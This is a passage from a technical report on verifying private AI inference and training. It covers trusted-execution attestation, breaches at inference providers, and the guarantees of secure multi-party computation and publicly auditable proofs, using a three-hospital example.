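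This requires the verifier to also trust the TPM and the cloud company, which must guard its buildings and certify its chips honestly. Rezabek and colleagues argue that if the link to the TPM fails, the verifier can still use the ordinary attestation. Sakurai considers the TPM an unnecessary risk, because researchers have broken some TPMs without physical access. The TPM is also slower, taking 300 to 550 milliseconds to produce its evidence.

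TEE Anchor, Sakurai's own design, does not use a TPM. Every processor has a unique identifier, and the organisation that manages a server signs a certificate containing that server's identifier. The verifier checks the attestation as usual, then checks that its identifier matches the one in the certificate. An attacker who forges a report on his own server fails the second check, because the chip maker's certificate ties the report to his processor and the organisation has not signed a certificate for that processor. The second check took about five milliseconds in tests on Intel hardware.

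With TEE Anchor, the verifier has to trust the signing organisation to keep intruders away from its servers, buy those servers from reliable suppliers and revoke the certificate of any server it sells. Sakurai explicitly excludes attackers who can reach the organisation's own machines, so the design does not protect against a dishonest technician there.

The chip makers have similar schemes. AMD can issue registered cloud companies their own signing keys, and Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsements let a server's owner vouch for it. Sakurai describes Intel's scheme as a countermeasure to physical attacks, so Intel is evidently working on the problem even though its product's guarantee doesn't cover such attacks. Meta already publishes the identities of its authorised servers in external logs.

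None of this helps much if the organisation that signs the certificate is the one under suspicion. If hospital A hosts the server, its certificate shows hospitals B and C only that the server is in A's building, which is what worries them. They might prefer the Proof of Cloud Alliance, a group of independent organisations that keeps a shared registry of processors and their locations. Its members can inspect a machine in person, and a majority must approve each entry. B and C would then have to trust a majority of the members instead of A alone, but registration would be much slower and more expensive.

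### Connections to the wrong machine

As the previous section described, hospital A can tie an attestation to its encrypted session by checking that the report contains a hash of the session's key. Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden and his colleagues studied seven ways of tying attestations to connections. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports that none of them prevented a diversion, in which a client verifies a legitimate server but ends up sending its data to a malicious one. The affected systems include Meta's Private Processing and Edgeless Systems' Contrast.

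The underlying weakness is again that a measurement identifies a program, not a particular machine. Two servers running the same program have the same measurement, so hospital A cannot use it to tell a server in a guarded data centre from one in somebody's garage.

Sakurai thinks the danger is limited, because a copy that runs the right program in an intact TEE protects the hospital's data as well as the original does. A diversion therefore matters only if someone can physically attack the copy. Sakurai also discusses an attack in which someone relays messages between the client and a genuine machine and reads them on the way. If the report includes the server's key or certificate, as in hospital A's procedure, this attacker also needs a private key from inside the TEE or from the system that signs its reports. Sakurai assumes that only a physical attack can reveal such a key, and concludes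 that TEE Anchor would stop both attacks.

That assumption is doubtful because it ignores bugs in the software inside the TEE. In November 2026, an attacker used such a bug to run code on a server at the provider NEAR AI. A private key stolen this way would come from a machine with the right owner in the right building, so a certificate for its processor would not help.

A more direct remedy is formal analysis, in which researchers model a protocol mathematically and either prove that no sequence of messages lets an attacker break its guarantee or find one that does. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets internet standards, has made such analysis part of its work on attested connections. The verifier has to trust that the model includes the attacks that matter and that the software follows the model, but doesn't have to trust another company.

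Meta's experience suggests that an ordinary audit can miss problems of this kind. Before Meta launched Private Processing, an audit by Trail of Bits found that the system's attestations contained no fresh value from the client, so an attacker who broke into a machine once could keep impersonating it indefinitely. Meta fixed this by adding a random number from each connection to the attestations. Three months after Trail of Bits described the fix, SC Media still listed Private Processing among the systems open to diversion.

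### Breaches at Phala and NEAR AI

In November 2026, two companies that sell private inference had security breaches that did not involve any failure of the hardware.

The breach at Phala came to light through an experiment by the security company Dragos. *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026) describes how Dragos sent about two million prompts to AI services over several months. Each prompt contained fake login credentials, so if anyone tried to use them, Dragos could tell which prompt had been read. At least three providers showed signs of a leak. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many AI providers, removed three providers and withdrew its "zero data retention" label from 125 model endpoints, some only as a precaution. OpenRouter's *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026) does not name the three, but it links to an incident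 report from Phala, and Miller believes Phala was one of them.

Phala runs models only in TEEs, so its customers had reason to expect better protection. But according to Miller, the breached server was in a developer mode that bypassed the TEE's protection, and the attacker also got into a monitoring dashboard outside the TEE. He concludes that the TEE, used properly, should have stopped the attack. Someone had reported similar problems to Phala before.

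In an earlier incident in June, a flaw in Phala's management system let an attacker alter some customers' protected machines, possibly exposing secrets stored there, according to Phala's *Security incident notice* (2026). Its *Post-Mortem* (2026) adds that the company fixed the flaw and reversed all the changes.

NEAR AI used a TEE, but an attacker exploited vulnerable software inside it. NEAR AI's *Security Incident Report* (2026) traces the breach to a flaw in SGLang, an open-source program for running AI models, which let the attacker run code on one server. On 8 November, the attacker could have observed the requests on that server, including confidential ones. The attacker also took account details for about 100 users, and data including chat histories from 18 AI agents that ran outside the TEE. NEAR AI has since fixed the flaw on all its servers. It acknowledges in the report that confidential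 computing does not protect against vulnerabilities in the software inside the protected environment.

The attestation for that server may have been accurate, since it identified the published program and the flaw was part of that program. NEAR AI reports only a loss of privacy. But someone who can run code next to a model can presumably also change its answers, so users could not rely on the attestation for integrity during that period either.

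NEAR AI's software was public, and Teemoon, a company that makes an Android app for NEAR AI's service, had reviewed every release since July. Miller writes that Teemoon's reviewers noticed in August that some of SGLang's control functions required no password, but they missed the two other flaws that turned this into a breach.

### The flaw in Venice's encryption

Venice, which resells access to models that run in Phala's and NEAR AI's TEEs, promises users of its encrypted service that only the TEE can decrypt their prompts. In November 2026, a researcher known as KTibow showed that a Venice employee, or anyone who broke into Venice's servers, could read the model's answers. The servers handled the key that encrypts those answers, so an attacker with access to them could substitute a different key. KTibow warned that this could expose the earlier conversation too.

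Miller's own review and three other volunteer reviews, two of them by the developer Juraj Bednar, had missed this flaw. The reviews were still useful. *Hardware attestation for end-to-end encrypted AI inference* (Bednar, 2026) reported several other gaps in August. The system that decrypts prompts ran a development image, which assembled part of its code at start-up instead of loading a fixed, measured program. An operator might also have been able to log in without leaving any sign in the attestation.

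Bednar also found that the attested claims did not cover the model's weights or the software that runs it. A user could therefore verify quite a lot about who could read a prompt, but not which model had answered it. Bednar still considers this much better evidence than an ordinary provider's promise not to keep logs.

### What outside audits add

Paid auditors with inside access can find more problems than volunteers do. Trail of Bits found 28 in Meta's system before its launch, eight of them high-severity. Some could have let a malicious insider or host change what the protected machine did without invalidating its attestation, because the machine relied on configuration data that the measurement did not cover. Meta fixed 16 problems completely and four partly. It left the other eight, all minor, unfixed and published its reasons.

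Trail of Bits attributes these problems to how Meta built and deployed the system, not to the basic idea of a TEE, and expects other companies to make the same mistakes. Miller's account of the smaller providers supports this. He knows of no private-inference provider that offers a bug bounty (payment to outsiders who report flaws) for this software.

Users who rely on an audit must also trust the auditor's competence and its independence from the company that pays it. They also need to know that the audited version is the one still running, which again depends on reproducible builds. Trail of Bits reports that Meta has made progress towards these but that full reproducibility remains difficult.

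## What does secure multi-party computation guarantee to its participants?

With secure multi-party computation (MPC), the hospitals have to assume that no more than a certain number of participants are cheating together, but they do not have to trust a chip maker or the company that houses a server. Protocols differ greatly in how many cheaters they tolerate and in what happens when somebody cheats, so a hospital that knows only that a result came from MPC has little basis for deciding whether to rely on it.

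### Adding up three counts

Suppose hospitals A, B and C have 12, 7 and 20 cases of a disease and want to know only the total. They calculate modulo 101, keeping only the remainder after dividing by 101. Each hospital uses secret sharing, as in the earlier example with 40 cases. It splits its count into three random shares, keeps one and sends one to each of the other hospitals.

| | Share held by A | Share held by B | Share held by C | Sum modulo 101 |
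|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's count | 45 | 80 | 89 | 12 |
| B's count | 30 | 66 | 12 | 7 |
| C's count | 91 | 5 | 25 | 20 |
| Sum modulo 101 | 65 | 50 | 25 | 39 |

Each hospital adds up the shares in its own column and announces the result. The three results, 65, 50 and 25, add up to 140, which is 39 modulo 101. B and C cannot work out A's count from the shares 80 and 89, even together, because A's own share could be anything from 0 to 100. They can still find A's count by subtracting their own counts from the total, which no protocol can prevent.

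This protocol is secure against semi-honest parties but does not stop a malicious one from changing the result. If C announces 26 instead of 25, the total becomes 40, and nobody notices because 26 is as plausible as 25. If C announces last, it can hear the other two numbers and choose its own to produce any total it likes.

### Tags that expose a changed value

SPDZ has become the standard protocol for computations in which most of the participants may be cheating. *Multiparty Computation from Somewhat Homomorphic Encryption* (Damgård, Pastro and colleagues, 2012) describes its design, which is meant to withstand malicious behaviour by all participants but one. Before the computation, the hospitals jointly create a random key α. Each holds a share of it, and none knows the whole key. Every value x in the computation has a tag, αx, which the hospitals also hold in shares.

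Suppose α is 5. The tags of 12, 7 and 20 are 60, 35 and 100, which add up to 195, or 94 modulo 101. This is also the tag of the total, since 5 × 39 = 195. Each hospital can therefore get its share of the total's tag by adding its shares of the individual tags, without knowing α.

To check the total, each hospital first commits to its share of the total and its share of the tag. The hospitals then reveal α, open the commitments, and check that the tag equals α times the total. To change the total to 40, C has to change the tag from 94 to 99 by adding 5 to its share of the tag. But C must commit to that share before it learns α. Changing the total by any amount d requires adding αd to the tag, so C has to guess α, and its chance of guessing correctly is about 1 in 101.

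Like a message authentication code, these tags convince only the participants, because anyone who knows α can make a valid one.

A 1 in 101 chance is far too high for real use. Damgård and colleagues tested SPDZ with a modulus of about 2⁶⁴, so a guess at α succeeds about once in 18 billion billion attempts. The soundness error of the whole protocol can be higher, because it depends on the weakest check. In their tests, the weakest check was a zero-knowledge proof in the preparation phase, with an error of 2⁻⁴⁰, or about one in a trillion. Repeating the proofs would reduce this error to 2⁻⁸⁰ and at most double the time they take.

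### Protecting multiplications

Training a model also requires multiplying hidden numbers, which the hospitals cannot do by working on their shares separately. SPDZ solves this with triples of hidden random numbers a, b and c, where c = ab, which the hospitals prepare in advance. To multiply x by y, they reveal x − a and y − b and use the identity

xy = c + (x − a)b + (y − b)a + (x − a)(y − b)

For example, let x = 12 and y = 7, and let the triple be a = 3, b = 2 and c = 6. The hospitals reveal x − a = 9 and y − b = 5. Someone who doesn't know a and b can't learn anything about x or y from these. The formula then gives 6 + 9 × 2 + 5 × 3 + 9 × 5 = 84. Its only hidden numbers are a, b and c, and the hospitals only have to multiply these by public numbers and add, which each can do with its own shares. They must use a new triple every time, because using the same a twice would reveal the difference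 between two hidden values.

C could cheat here by falsifying a revealed number, but the tags protect against this. The hospitals wait until the end, then check one random combination of all the revealed numbers before anyone sees the result. They choose the random coefficients only after C has introduced its errors, so C cannot arrange for those errors to cancel out.

C could also spoil a triple during the preparation, so that c does not equal ab. To detect this, the hospitals "sacrifice" a second triple. After both triples are fixed, they choose a random number t and compute a value equal to te − e′, where e is the error in the first triple and e′ the error in the second. If the first triple is wrong, this value is zero for only one choice of t, so a bad triple passes about one time in 101 in the toy example, and practically never with a 64-bit modulus. If the check passes, the hospitals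 discard the second triple and use the first.

### What happens when somebody cheats

Cryptographers define the security of these protocols by comparison with an imaginary trusted party who collects everyone's inputs, computes the function and hands out the results. According to *Fairness Versus Guaranteed Output Delivery in Secure Multiparty Computation* (Cohen and Lindell, 2016), a protocol is secure if cheating participants can do no more harm in it than they could with the trusted party. The definition has several versions, which differ in how far cheating participants can interfere with the delivery of the result.

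| Guarantee | What hospital C can still do |
|---|---|
| Security with abort | Stop the computation, possibly after learning the result itself |
| Identifiable abort | The same, but the others find out that C was responsible |
| Fairness | Stop the computation, but only if nobody learns the result |
| Guaranteed output | Nothing: A and B receive a correct result whatever C does |

SPDZ provides only security with abort. Suppose the hospitals have used it to train a valuable model. C can commit to a false share at the end, wait for A and B to open theirs, and work out the model from their shares and its own true one. A and B see that the tags don't match and reject the result. They know somebody cheated, but not who, and C is the only one with the model.

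An organisation that can cheat anonymously has little to fear, which weakens Korneev and Ramon's argument that well-known organisations will behave to protect their reputations. Damgård and colleagues write that a protocol could identify the cheat, but that they did not know how to do this without making it less efficient for large groups. With identifiable abort, A and B could exclude C and start again, whereas under SPDZ, C could ruin one run after another.

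A protocol can be fair without guaranteeing an output. Cohen and Lindell show this by taking a protocol with guaranteed output and adding a first step in which every participant has to say "OK". Any participant can now stop the protocol by staying silent, so it no longer guarantees an output. But it is still fair, because nobody has learned anything at that point.

### Why fairness usually needs an honest majority

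SPDZ does not guarantee fairness, and a better design could not fix this. Cleve (1986) proved in *Limits on the Security of Coin Flips* that fairness is impossible in general if half or more of the participants may cheat.

The proof concerns two parties who want to agree on a random bit by exchanging messages. At every point, each party needs a fallback bit to use if the other stops responding. Before the first message, the two fallbacks are independent, so they match only by chance. By the end, they have to match. At some point in between, one party must therefore have information about the outcome that the other's fallback does not yet reflect. If that party dislikes the outcome, it can quit then and leave the other with the older fallback.

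Cleve constructed 4r + 1 such cheating strategies for a protocol with r rounds of messages and calculated their average bias on the coin. If honest parties always agree on the bit, at least one strategy shifts the probability of an outcome by 1/(8r + 2) or more. In a protocol with 100 rounds, a cheat could raise a 50% chance to at least 50.12%. Cryptographers want a cheat's advantage to shrink faster than any fixed inverse power of the protocol's length, which Cleve's result rules out. Beimel, Omri and Orlov's *Protocols for Multiparty Coin Toss With Dishonest Majority* states the version for larger groups, where the possible bias is again of the order of 1/r when at least half of the parties may be malicious. No method can make every function fair, because it would also make coin flips fair.

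Cohen and Lindell mention two exceptions to this limit, the logical OR and a majority vote among three parties. Any number of parties can compute the OR fairly, however many of them cheat. The hospitals could use it to find out whether any of them has seen a case of a rare disease. Both functions output a single bit and are much simpler than training a model.

Stronger guarantees are possible if a majority of the parties are honest. Beaver showed in *Multiparty Protocols Tolerating Half Faulty Processors* that they can then compute any function correctly and privately without relying on unproven cryptographic assumptions, provided that they have a broadcast channel, which ensures that everyone receives the same message. According to Cohen and Lindell, if fewer than a third of the parties cheat, output can be guaranteed for every function without such a channel. If at least a third but fewer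 than half cheat, every function can still be computed fairly without the channel, but guaranteed output generally requires it. Three hospitals with one cheat among them fall into this second case. They could build the channel with digital signatures if they knew one another's public keys beforehand.

### Three servers with overlapping shares

A common design for an honest majority is replicated sharing, in which each of three servers holds two of the three shares. In the example, hospital A split its count of 12 into 45, 80 and 89. Server 1 would hold 80 and 89, server 2 would hold 45 and 89, and server 3 would hold 45 and 80. When server 1 needs the missing 45, both other servers send it. If one of them sends 46 instead, server 1 detects the mismatch and stops. This check requires no key or tags. The servers still need a separate check on multiplications, because a cheating server can add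 an error to the product.

With replicated sharing, however, any two servers together hold all three shares and can read the data. With SPDZ, one honest participant is enough to keep the inputs private and prevent a false result. SPDZ is therefore the better choice if the hospitals do the computing themselves and A will not assume that B and C will never collude. Replicated sharing is better if three independent institutions run the servers and it is very important to the hospitals that they get a result. They then need a protocol that continues after an error instead of stopping like server 1.

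The protocol in *Robust and Verifiable MPC with Applications to Linear Machine Learning Inference* (Wang, Dani and colleagues, 2025) identifies cheating servers and still delivers a result when up to n − 2 of n servers cheat. It adds a third party that must follow the protocol. When one server accuses another, the third party checks the accusation against the accused server's commitment. If the accusation is true, the third party releases a key that lets the remaining servers recover the cheating server's share and continue the computation. The limit is n − 2 because if n − 1 servers cheated and their shares were recovered, the last server could combine those shares with its own and read the input.

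This doesn't contradict Cleve's result, because the protocol assumes that the third party and the client who supplies the data are honest in the ways the guarantee requires. Hospitals that can agree on such a third party get a much stronger guarantee than SPDZ's, but agreeing may be difficult for hospitals that distrust one another enough to need MPC.

### What even the strongest protocols leave open

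Cohen and Lindell list three things that a malicious participant can always do: refuse to take part, enter a different input, or stop before the end. Guaranteed output ensures that the others still get a result if a participant stops, but no grade of security prevents false inputs. If C enters 30 cases instead of 20, the total is 49 and its tag is valid, because the tag shows only that nobody changed the number after C entered it. Poisoned training data would pass the check for the same reason.

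MPC also does not check whether the function the participants chose is safe or correct. If only A and B took part, each could subtract its own count from the total and learn the other's. The protocol protects the computation, so the hospitals have to decide separately whether the result is safe to reveal. If the agreed training program contains a bug, MPC runs it with the bug.

Every guarantee holds only up to a certain number of cheating participants, and the honest ones get no warning when that number is exceeded. In the three-server design, if servers 2 and 3 both send 46 instead of 45, server 1 receives two matching copies and accepts them. The records of that run look the same as those of an honest run.

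### The guarantees of current machine-learning systems

Most research on MPC for large language models concerns private inference, in which a client has a confidential prompt, a company has a confidential model, and neither wants to reveal its data to the other. *A Graph-Based Analysis of Comparability, Scale, and Attribution in Private Transformer Inference* (Das, Azad and Saxena, 2026) examined 62 such systems from 2022 to 2026. Some use homomorphic encryption, which allows calculations on encrypted data, either alone or with MPC. Most of the 62 assume semi-honest parties, so they do not offer even security with abort.

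Newer systems such as *SecDTD* (2026), *EncFormer* (2026), *FESC* (2026) and *DegreeSpar* (2026) still assume that both the client and the server are semi-honest. If the server deviates from the protocol in any of these systems, the client has no guarantee that the answer is correct.

The survey *Private Transformer Inference in MLaaS* (2025) acknowledges that existing systems are less resistant to malicious parties. In its example, a participant refuses to send data, so the client gets no answer but the data stays private. This case is rather mild because the client notices. A server that sends false values could produce a wrong answer that looks normal. It could also threaten privacy. Xue, Li and colleagues (2026) warn in *Trusted Hardware Acceleration for Malicious-Secure Function Secret Sharing* that after someone tampers with a computation, whether it fails can reveal something about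 the hidden data.

The weaker assumption also makes reported speeds hard to interpret. Das and colleagues compared all 1,891 pairs of systems and found only one pair with directly comparable results. The reasons include differences in the assumed attacker, in the models, in what the systems keep private and in which overheads the papers measure. They also note that two systems can have the same reported overhead while providing quite different security, for example because one relies on a third server that must not collude with the others.

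*High-Throughput and Scalable Secure Inference Protocols for Deep Learning* (2026) cites several systems that withstand malicious parties, including Helix, a 2025 protocol for inference among many parties, and the older Falcon and Tetrad, which also support training. Falcon uses three servers and Tetrad four, and both assume that at most one server cheats. *Efficient and High-Accuracy Private CNN Inference with Helper-Assisted Malicious Security* (2025) adds a helper to protect inference with convolutional networks, which are used mainly for images.

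Xue and colleagues combine multi-party computation with trusted hardware. They report that most systems that run function secret sharing (a technique that shares functions instead of values) on graphics processors assume semi-honest parties. In their design, each server has a small protected module beside its graphics processor. The module prepares the random numbers and checks every revealed value against three independent tags. The soundness error of these checks is about 2⁻¹⁴⁸, even over four billion batches of values. They estimate that a query to BERT-Base, a small language model from 2018, would take 2.7 times as long as with a semi-honest version.

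This design provides security with abort but not fairness, and it does not stop a party from entering a false input. Its threat model also excludes physical attacks, so its users must make the same kind of assumption as users of a trusted execution environment. Xue and colleagues acknowledge that the modules see the inputs, and that function secret sharing adds no formal secrecy compared with computing directly inside them. Data privacy therefore depends on the hardware, which may make MPC less appealing.

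Even with perfect protection against malicious parties, a client could not know which model had produced the result, because the company could enter a smaller, cheaper model as its private input. To rule this out, the company would have to commit to a model in advance, and the protocol would have to check the model it enters against that commitment.

### Correct, but for which function?

MPC protocols usually calculate with whole numbers up to some limit, while neural networks use fractions, so a network's result under MPC can differ from its ordinary result in ways that no tag detects. If the three hospitals had 50, 40 and 30 cases, their protocol modulo 101 would report a total of 19 instead of 120. With α = 5, the tag would be 95 for either total, because 19 and 120 are equal modulo 101. Damgård and colleagues recommend a modulus large enough to prevent such an overflow, but the programmer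 has to work out how large that is.

Programs handle fractions with fixed-point arithmetic, which stores every number with a set number of digits after the point. With two decimal places, 0.37 becomes 37 and 0.58 becomes 58. Their product is 2,146, which stands for 0.2146, and the program has to cut it back to 21, or 0.21. Real systems use binary digits and keep more of them, but a large model performs billions of multiplications, and the small errors can add up.

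Some steps of a Transformer, such as the softmax function that turns scores into proportions, are very slow under MPC. Das and colleagues found that researchers mostly look for faster approximations of these steps instead of redesigning the protocols. Other systems skip part of the work, as *SecDTD* does by dropping some tokens during the computation.

*FESC* states that its security proof covers the function the system actually runs, including its approximations and fixed-point numbers, and treats numerical error separately. This definition is sensible, but under it even a malicious-secure protocol would guarantee only the approximated model's answer, which may differ from the original model's. Finding out how accurate the answers are therefore requires testing the version that runs under MPC.

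## How can someone outside a multi-party computation check its result?

SPDZ protects each hospital from cheating by the other two, but it does not protect the regulator if all three collude. To report 40 cases when the true total is 39, they can combine their shares of the key α, compute the matching tag for 40 and write a record of the protocol in which every check succeeds. Even an honest record would not convince an outsider, because the protocol reveals α at the end and, as Damgård and colleagues note, anyone who knows α can forge tags.

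The people who most need to check a result often take no part in computing it. *Publicly Auditable Secure Multi-Party Computation* (Baum, Damgård and Orlandi, 2014) gives the examples of elections and auctions, where a few servers compute a result from the inputs of many voters or bidders. The hospitals would also be outsiders if they handed their shares to three servers run by other organisations.

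### A transcript that anyone can check

Baum and colleagues designed a version of SPDZ whose result anyone can check from the transcript, even if all the servers are corrupt. In protocols of this kind, the parties post commitments to their inputs before they start, using a bulletin board, a public record that everyone can read and nobody can alter.

Commitments that can be added together are enough for an outsider to check a sum. If the hospitals post such commitments to their counts of 12, 7 and 20, they can open the combined commitment only to 39. This holds even if they collude, because sharing all their secrets doesn't let them open a commitment to a different value.

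Multiplication works similarly. If commitments to the hidden numbers a, b and c of an SPDZ triple are on the board, anyone can combine them with the revealed values x − a and y − b to get a commitment to xy. But the regulator also has to know that c = ab. In ordinary SPDZ, the hospitals test this with a random number they choose together, and three colluding hospitals could choose one that lets a bad triple pass. An auditable protocol therefore needs public zero-knowledge proofs that c = ab.

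According to Bontekoe and colleagues, schemes of this type rely only on standard cryptographic assumptions, but the checker has to go through the entire transcript. Baum and colleagues put the servers' work at about twice that of SPDZ's online phase, which is modest. The regulator's work is the bigger problem because it grows with the length of the computation. Checking the sum of three counts is trivial, but training a model takes billions of multiplications, and checking a commitment for each one would probably take longer than training the model without privacy protection.

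### One short proof, made jointly

A zk-SNARK is a zero-knowledge proof that stays short and quick to check even when the computation is long. It is typically a few kilobytes, and checking it takes tens of milliseconds. Normally one party makes the proof and must know all the secret data, but none of the three hospitals does. *Experimenting with Collaborative zk-SNARKs* (Ozdemir and Boneh, 2022) solves this by running the program that makes the proof as a multi-party computation. The hospitals get a single proof about all their records without pooling them.

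Making a zk-SNARK typically takes thousands of times longer than checking the statement directly, and MPC can slow a program down by a similar factor, so combining them could be millions of times slower. Ozdemir and Boneh avoid most of this slowdown because the slowest steps in making a proof are weighted sums of hidden numbers with public weights. Each hospital can calculate such a sum from its own shares, and the results add up to the right answer, as they did for the three counts.

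Over a fast connection (3 gigabits per second), several provers took about as long as a single prover when the protocol assumed an honest majority. With SPDZ, which keeps the data private as long as one prover is honest, they took about twice as long because they had to repeat the work on the tags. Slow connections make the difference much larger.

In one of the paper's examples, three banks want to prove that a client's net assets exceed some threshold. Ozdemir and Boneh estimate that a proof about 2,900 transactions would take 165 seconds. It would involve about a million constraints, equations that each check roughly one multiplication. More than four fifths of them only check that the transactions match the banks' earlier commitments.

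Kanjalkar, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Publicly Auditable MPC-as-a-Service with succinct verification and universal setup*, apply a similar idea to servers that compute for many clients. In their test with 32 servers, an auction with 125 bidders took four minutes, including 20 seconds to make the proof, and an auditor could check the result in 50 milliseconds. Auditability added about 10% overhead to the computation. They also ran a log-rank test, which medical researchers use to compare patients' survival.

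The main weakness of these designs is the trusted setup. Somebody has to create the proof system's public parameters from a secret random number and then destroy that number, because anyone who keeps it can forge proofs. If the three hospitals ran the setup themselves, they could collude to forge a proof, which is what the regulator fears. Bontekoe and colleagues conclude that outsiders would have to take part in the setup, which they call a big inconvenience.

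Kanjalkar and colleagues reduce this inconvenience by using one setup for all programs up to a certain size. Earlier designs needed a new setup after every change to the program, even a bug fix. Others can also add their own secret randomness to the parameters later. Forging a proof then requires every contributor's secret, so if the regulator contributes one and destroys it, it doesn't have to trust the other contributors.

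A hospital that dislikes the result can still refuse to take part, and then there is no proof. The proof shows that the provers together knew suitable records, but not that hospital A knew A's records, or even that there were three provers. The regulator therefore needs separate evidence, such as A's signature, that A's commitment came from A.

Later work has extended collaborative proofs. *Scalable Collaborative zk-SNARK* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) distributes the work of making the proof among the servers and adds protection against malicious ones. *Collaborative CP-NIZKs* (Alghazwi, Bontekoe and colleagues) builds joint proofs from separate modules that work directly with commitments. This may help with cases like the banks', where matching the commitments was most of the work.

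### Evidence against a caught cheater

A more efficient approach is to leave the result unproved and punish cheating. Under covert security, a cheater can succeed, but the honest parties catch each attempt with a fixed probability ε. Asharov and Orlandi, in *Calling out Cheaters*, point out that the risk of being caught may not deter a powerful organisation. If hospital B catches C, B knows that C is dishonest but cannot prove it to a judge, because B could have made up the exchange.

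In one two-party protocol, an honest party that catches the other cheating gets a certificate of the cheating that anyone can check. The certificate reveals nothing about the honest party's data, and nobody can forge one to frame an innocent party.

Even if the parties signed every message, a cheater who received a question it could not answer honestly could stop responding and leave no signed lie behind. Asharov and Orlandi therefore make each party prepare signed answers to all possible questions in advance. The other party receives only the answer to the question it chose, and the sender never learns which question that was. The other party therefore already has the evidence by the time a cheater could know it has been caught.

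Public evidence also changes how often the protocol has to catch cheats. Let U_h be the value to C of behaving honestly, U_c the value of cheating successfully and U_f the value of getting caught. Honesty is C's best choice if

ε > (U_c − U_h) / (U_c − U_f)

Suppose C gains nothing by being honest and 10 by cheating successfully. If C would lose only hospital B's trust, worth 10, by getting caught, the protocol has to catch more than half of all attempts to deter C. If C would lose 90 in a public scandal, catching just over a tenth is enough. A lower detection probability ε requires less duplicated work, so the protocol is faster.

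*Black-Box Transformations from Passive to Covert Security with Public Verifiability*, by Damgård, Orlandi and Simkin, presents general methods for adding this property to protocols that assume semi-honest parties. Most private-inference systems make that assumption, so these methods could be a practical way to improve them.

This approach suits the well-known organisations that Korneev and Ramon describe, which fear for their reputations. But the regulator learns very little from a run that appears normal. There may be no certificate because nobody cheated, because a cheater happened not to be caught, or because all the hospitals cheated together and none reported it.

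### Proofs about encrypted data

The hospitals could also leave the whole calculation to one server. They jointly create a pair of encryption keys, encrypt their records with the public key and each keep a share of the private key. Homomorphic encryption lets the server train the model on the encrypted records, and the hospitals decrypt the result together. The server cannot read the records or the model, but it could run a different program, and no one could tell from the encrypted result.

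To rule this out, the server can attach a zk-SNARK, a proof that the encrypted result follows from the encrypted records. Anyone can check the proof, even before the hospitals decrypt the result. Bontekoe and colleagues found four such schemes and considered them impractical for larger computations. Each calculation adds noise to the encrypted data, and the server has to refresh the data before the noise makes it unreadable. The most promising scheme works directly with the encrypted data's arithmetic but could not prove the refreshing step. Another scheme can prove that step, but doing so takes too much computation for realistic uses. These judgements date from 2023, so newer schemes may have overcome some of the limits.

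Faster methods exist, but they don't give outsiders a proof. The hospitals can encrypt a tag together with each value, but then only someone with the secret key can check the result, and in the most practical version they have to decrypt it first. Or the server can do the homomorphic calculation inside a trusted execution environment (TEE), which is much faster than making a proof but requires everyone to trust the hardware.

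A proof from the server would cover only the encrypted result, so the regulator would also need the hospitals to prove that they decrypted it correctly. Otherwise, three colluding hospitals could decrypt the result and announce a different one.

### When every party is corrupt

| Method | What an outsider can check | What the outsider must assume | Is a false result detectable if every party is corrupt? |
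|---|---|---|---|
| Public transcript | Commitments, and proofs for every step | The commitments are binding and nobody can alter the board | Yes |
| Collaborative proof | Commitments and one short proof | The same, and usually an honest setup | Yes |
| Covert security with public verifiability | A certificate, if somebody catches a cheater | At least one party is honest, and the parties have registered their signing keys | No |
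| Proof over encrypted data | The encrypted inputs and result, and the server's proof | Usually an honest setup | Yes for the encrypted result; the decryption needs its own proof |

Privacy is lost in all of these cases. Kanjalkar and colleagues describe auditable MPC as graceful degradation. As long as the number of corrupt servers is within the protocol's limit, the data stays private and the result is correct. Above that limit, the servers can pool their shares and read everything, but they still cannot make an auditor accept a false result, because a commitment stays binding even if the servers don't keep secrets from one another, as privacy requires.

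The audit cannot detect a loss of privacy. If three servers compute for the hospitals and secretly read all the records, the proof they publish is still valid. The hospitals therefore have to choose the servers as carefully as they would without a proof.

An MPC scheme that lets anyone check the result may still be insecure if all the computing parties collude. Bontekoe and colleagues describe one that is secure only if at least one party is honest. They consider that assumption undesirable in most cases where the public needs to check a result, and a regulator seems unlikely to accept it.

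### What the survey of 37 schemes found

Of the 37 schemes in the survey by Bontekoe and colleagues, 15 use MPC, 12 use homomorphic encryption, 5 use differential privacy (which adds random noise) and 4 use distributed ledgers such as blockchains. The last relies on a trusted third party for privacy, which they consider unsuitable for real use. Going by the survey's descriptions, about 25 of the 37 are publicly verifiable, including most of the MPC schemes but only four of those based on homomorphic encryption.

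It is much harder to tell how well the schemes perform. Bontekoe and colleagues found that surprisingly many of the papers do not discuss performance, and the rest measure it in very different ways. They call for public implementations so that others can compare the schemes fairly.

They also found that most of the papers don't address quantum computers. This matters more for publicly verifiable schemes than for others, because anyone can copy the published encrypted data and commitments now and try to break them decades later, when medical records may still be sensitive. Hospitals that train a second model on the same records would also benefit from reusing some of the work done for the first, but the papers include little or no discussion of this.

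### Tests on small models

The protocol by Wang and colleagues, which can recover a cheating server's share with the help of a third party, is also meant to be publicly verifiable. Every server holds commitments to all the other servers' shares and updates them as the computation proceeds. When a server opens a share, the others compare it with the updated commitment, so they can tell which server sent a false share. An outsider can repeat these comparisons using the published messages.

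Wang and colleagues tested the protocol with three servers on two models. The first was Network-A, a small neural network that researchers use as a benchmark. The second was a logistic regression on a breast-cancer dataset, with just 30 weights and a constant. The table shows the time per prediction.

| Test | SPDZ-type protocols | Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Network-A | 0.0036 s | 0.227 s |
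| Breast cancer, servers in one region | about 0.005 s | 0.077 s |
| Breast cancer, servers in three US regions | about 0.42 s | 0.11 s |

The new protocol was about 60 times slower on Network-A and 15 times slower on the breast-cancer model, where it also sent about 22 times as much data. It was faster across three regions only because it handles many queries in a batch, which spreads the network delays over all of them, so the last row is a poor comparison for a hospital with a single query. Its accuracy, 88.33%, was the same as without MPC.

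On Network-A, recovering the cheating server's share and finishing with the other two servers took 0.211 seconds, slightly less than a run with three honest servers.

These results are encouraging for very small models, but they are little evidence that the protocol would solve the regulator's problem. Wang and colleagues did not measure how long an outside audit takes. The protocol also relies on an honest client, so its guarantee would not cover a hospital under suspicion. Finally, they tested only predictions, and training requires far more computation.

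### What the regulator would receive

Suppose the hospitals train their model with a collaborative proof. The regulator would receive:

- the agreed training program, in the form that the proof system uses
- each hospital's commitment to its records, signed and posted on the bulletin board before the training
- the finished model and its fingerprint
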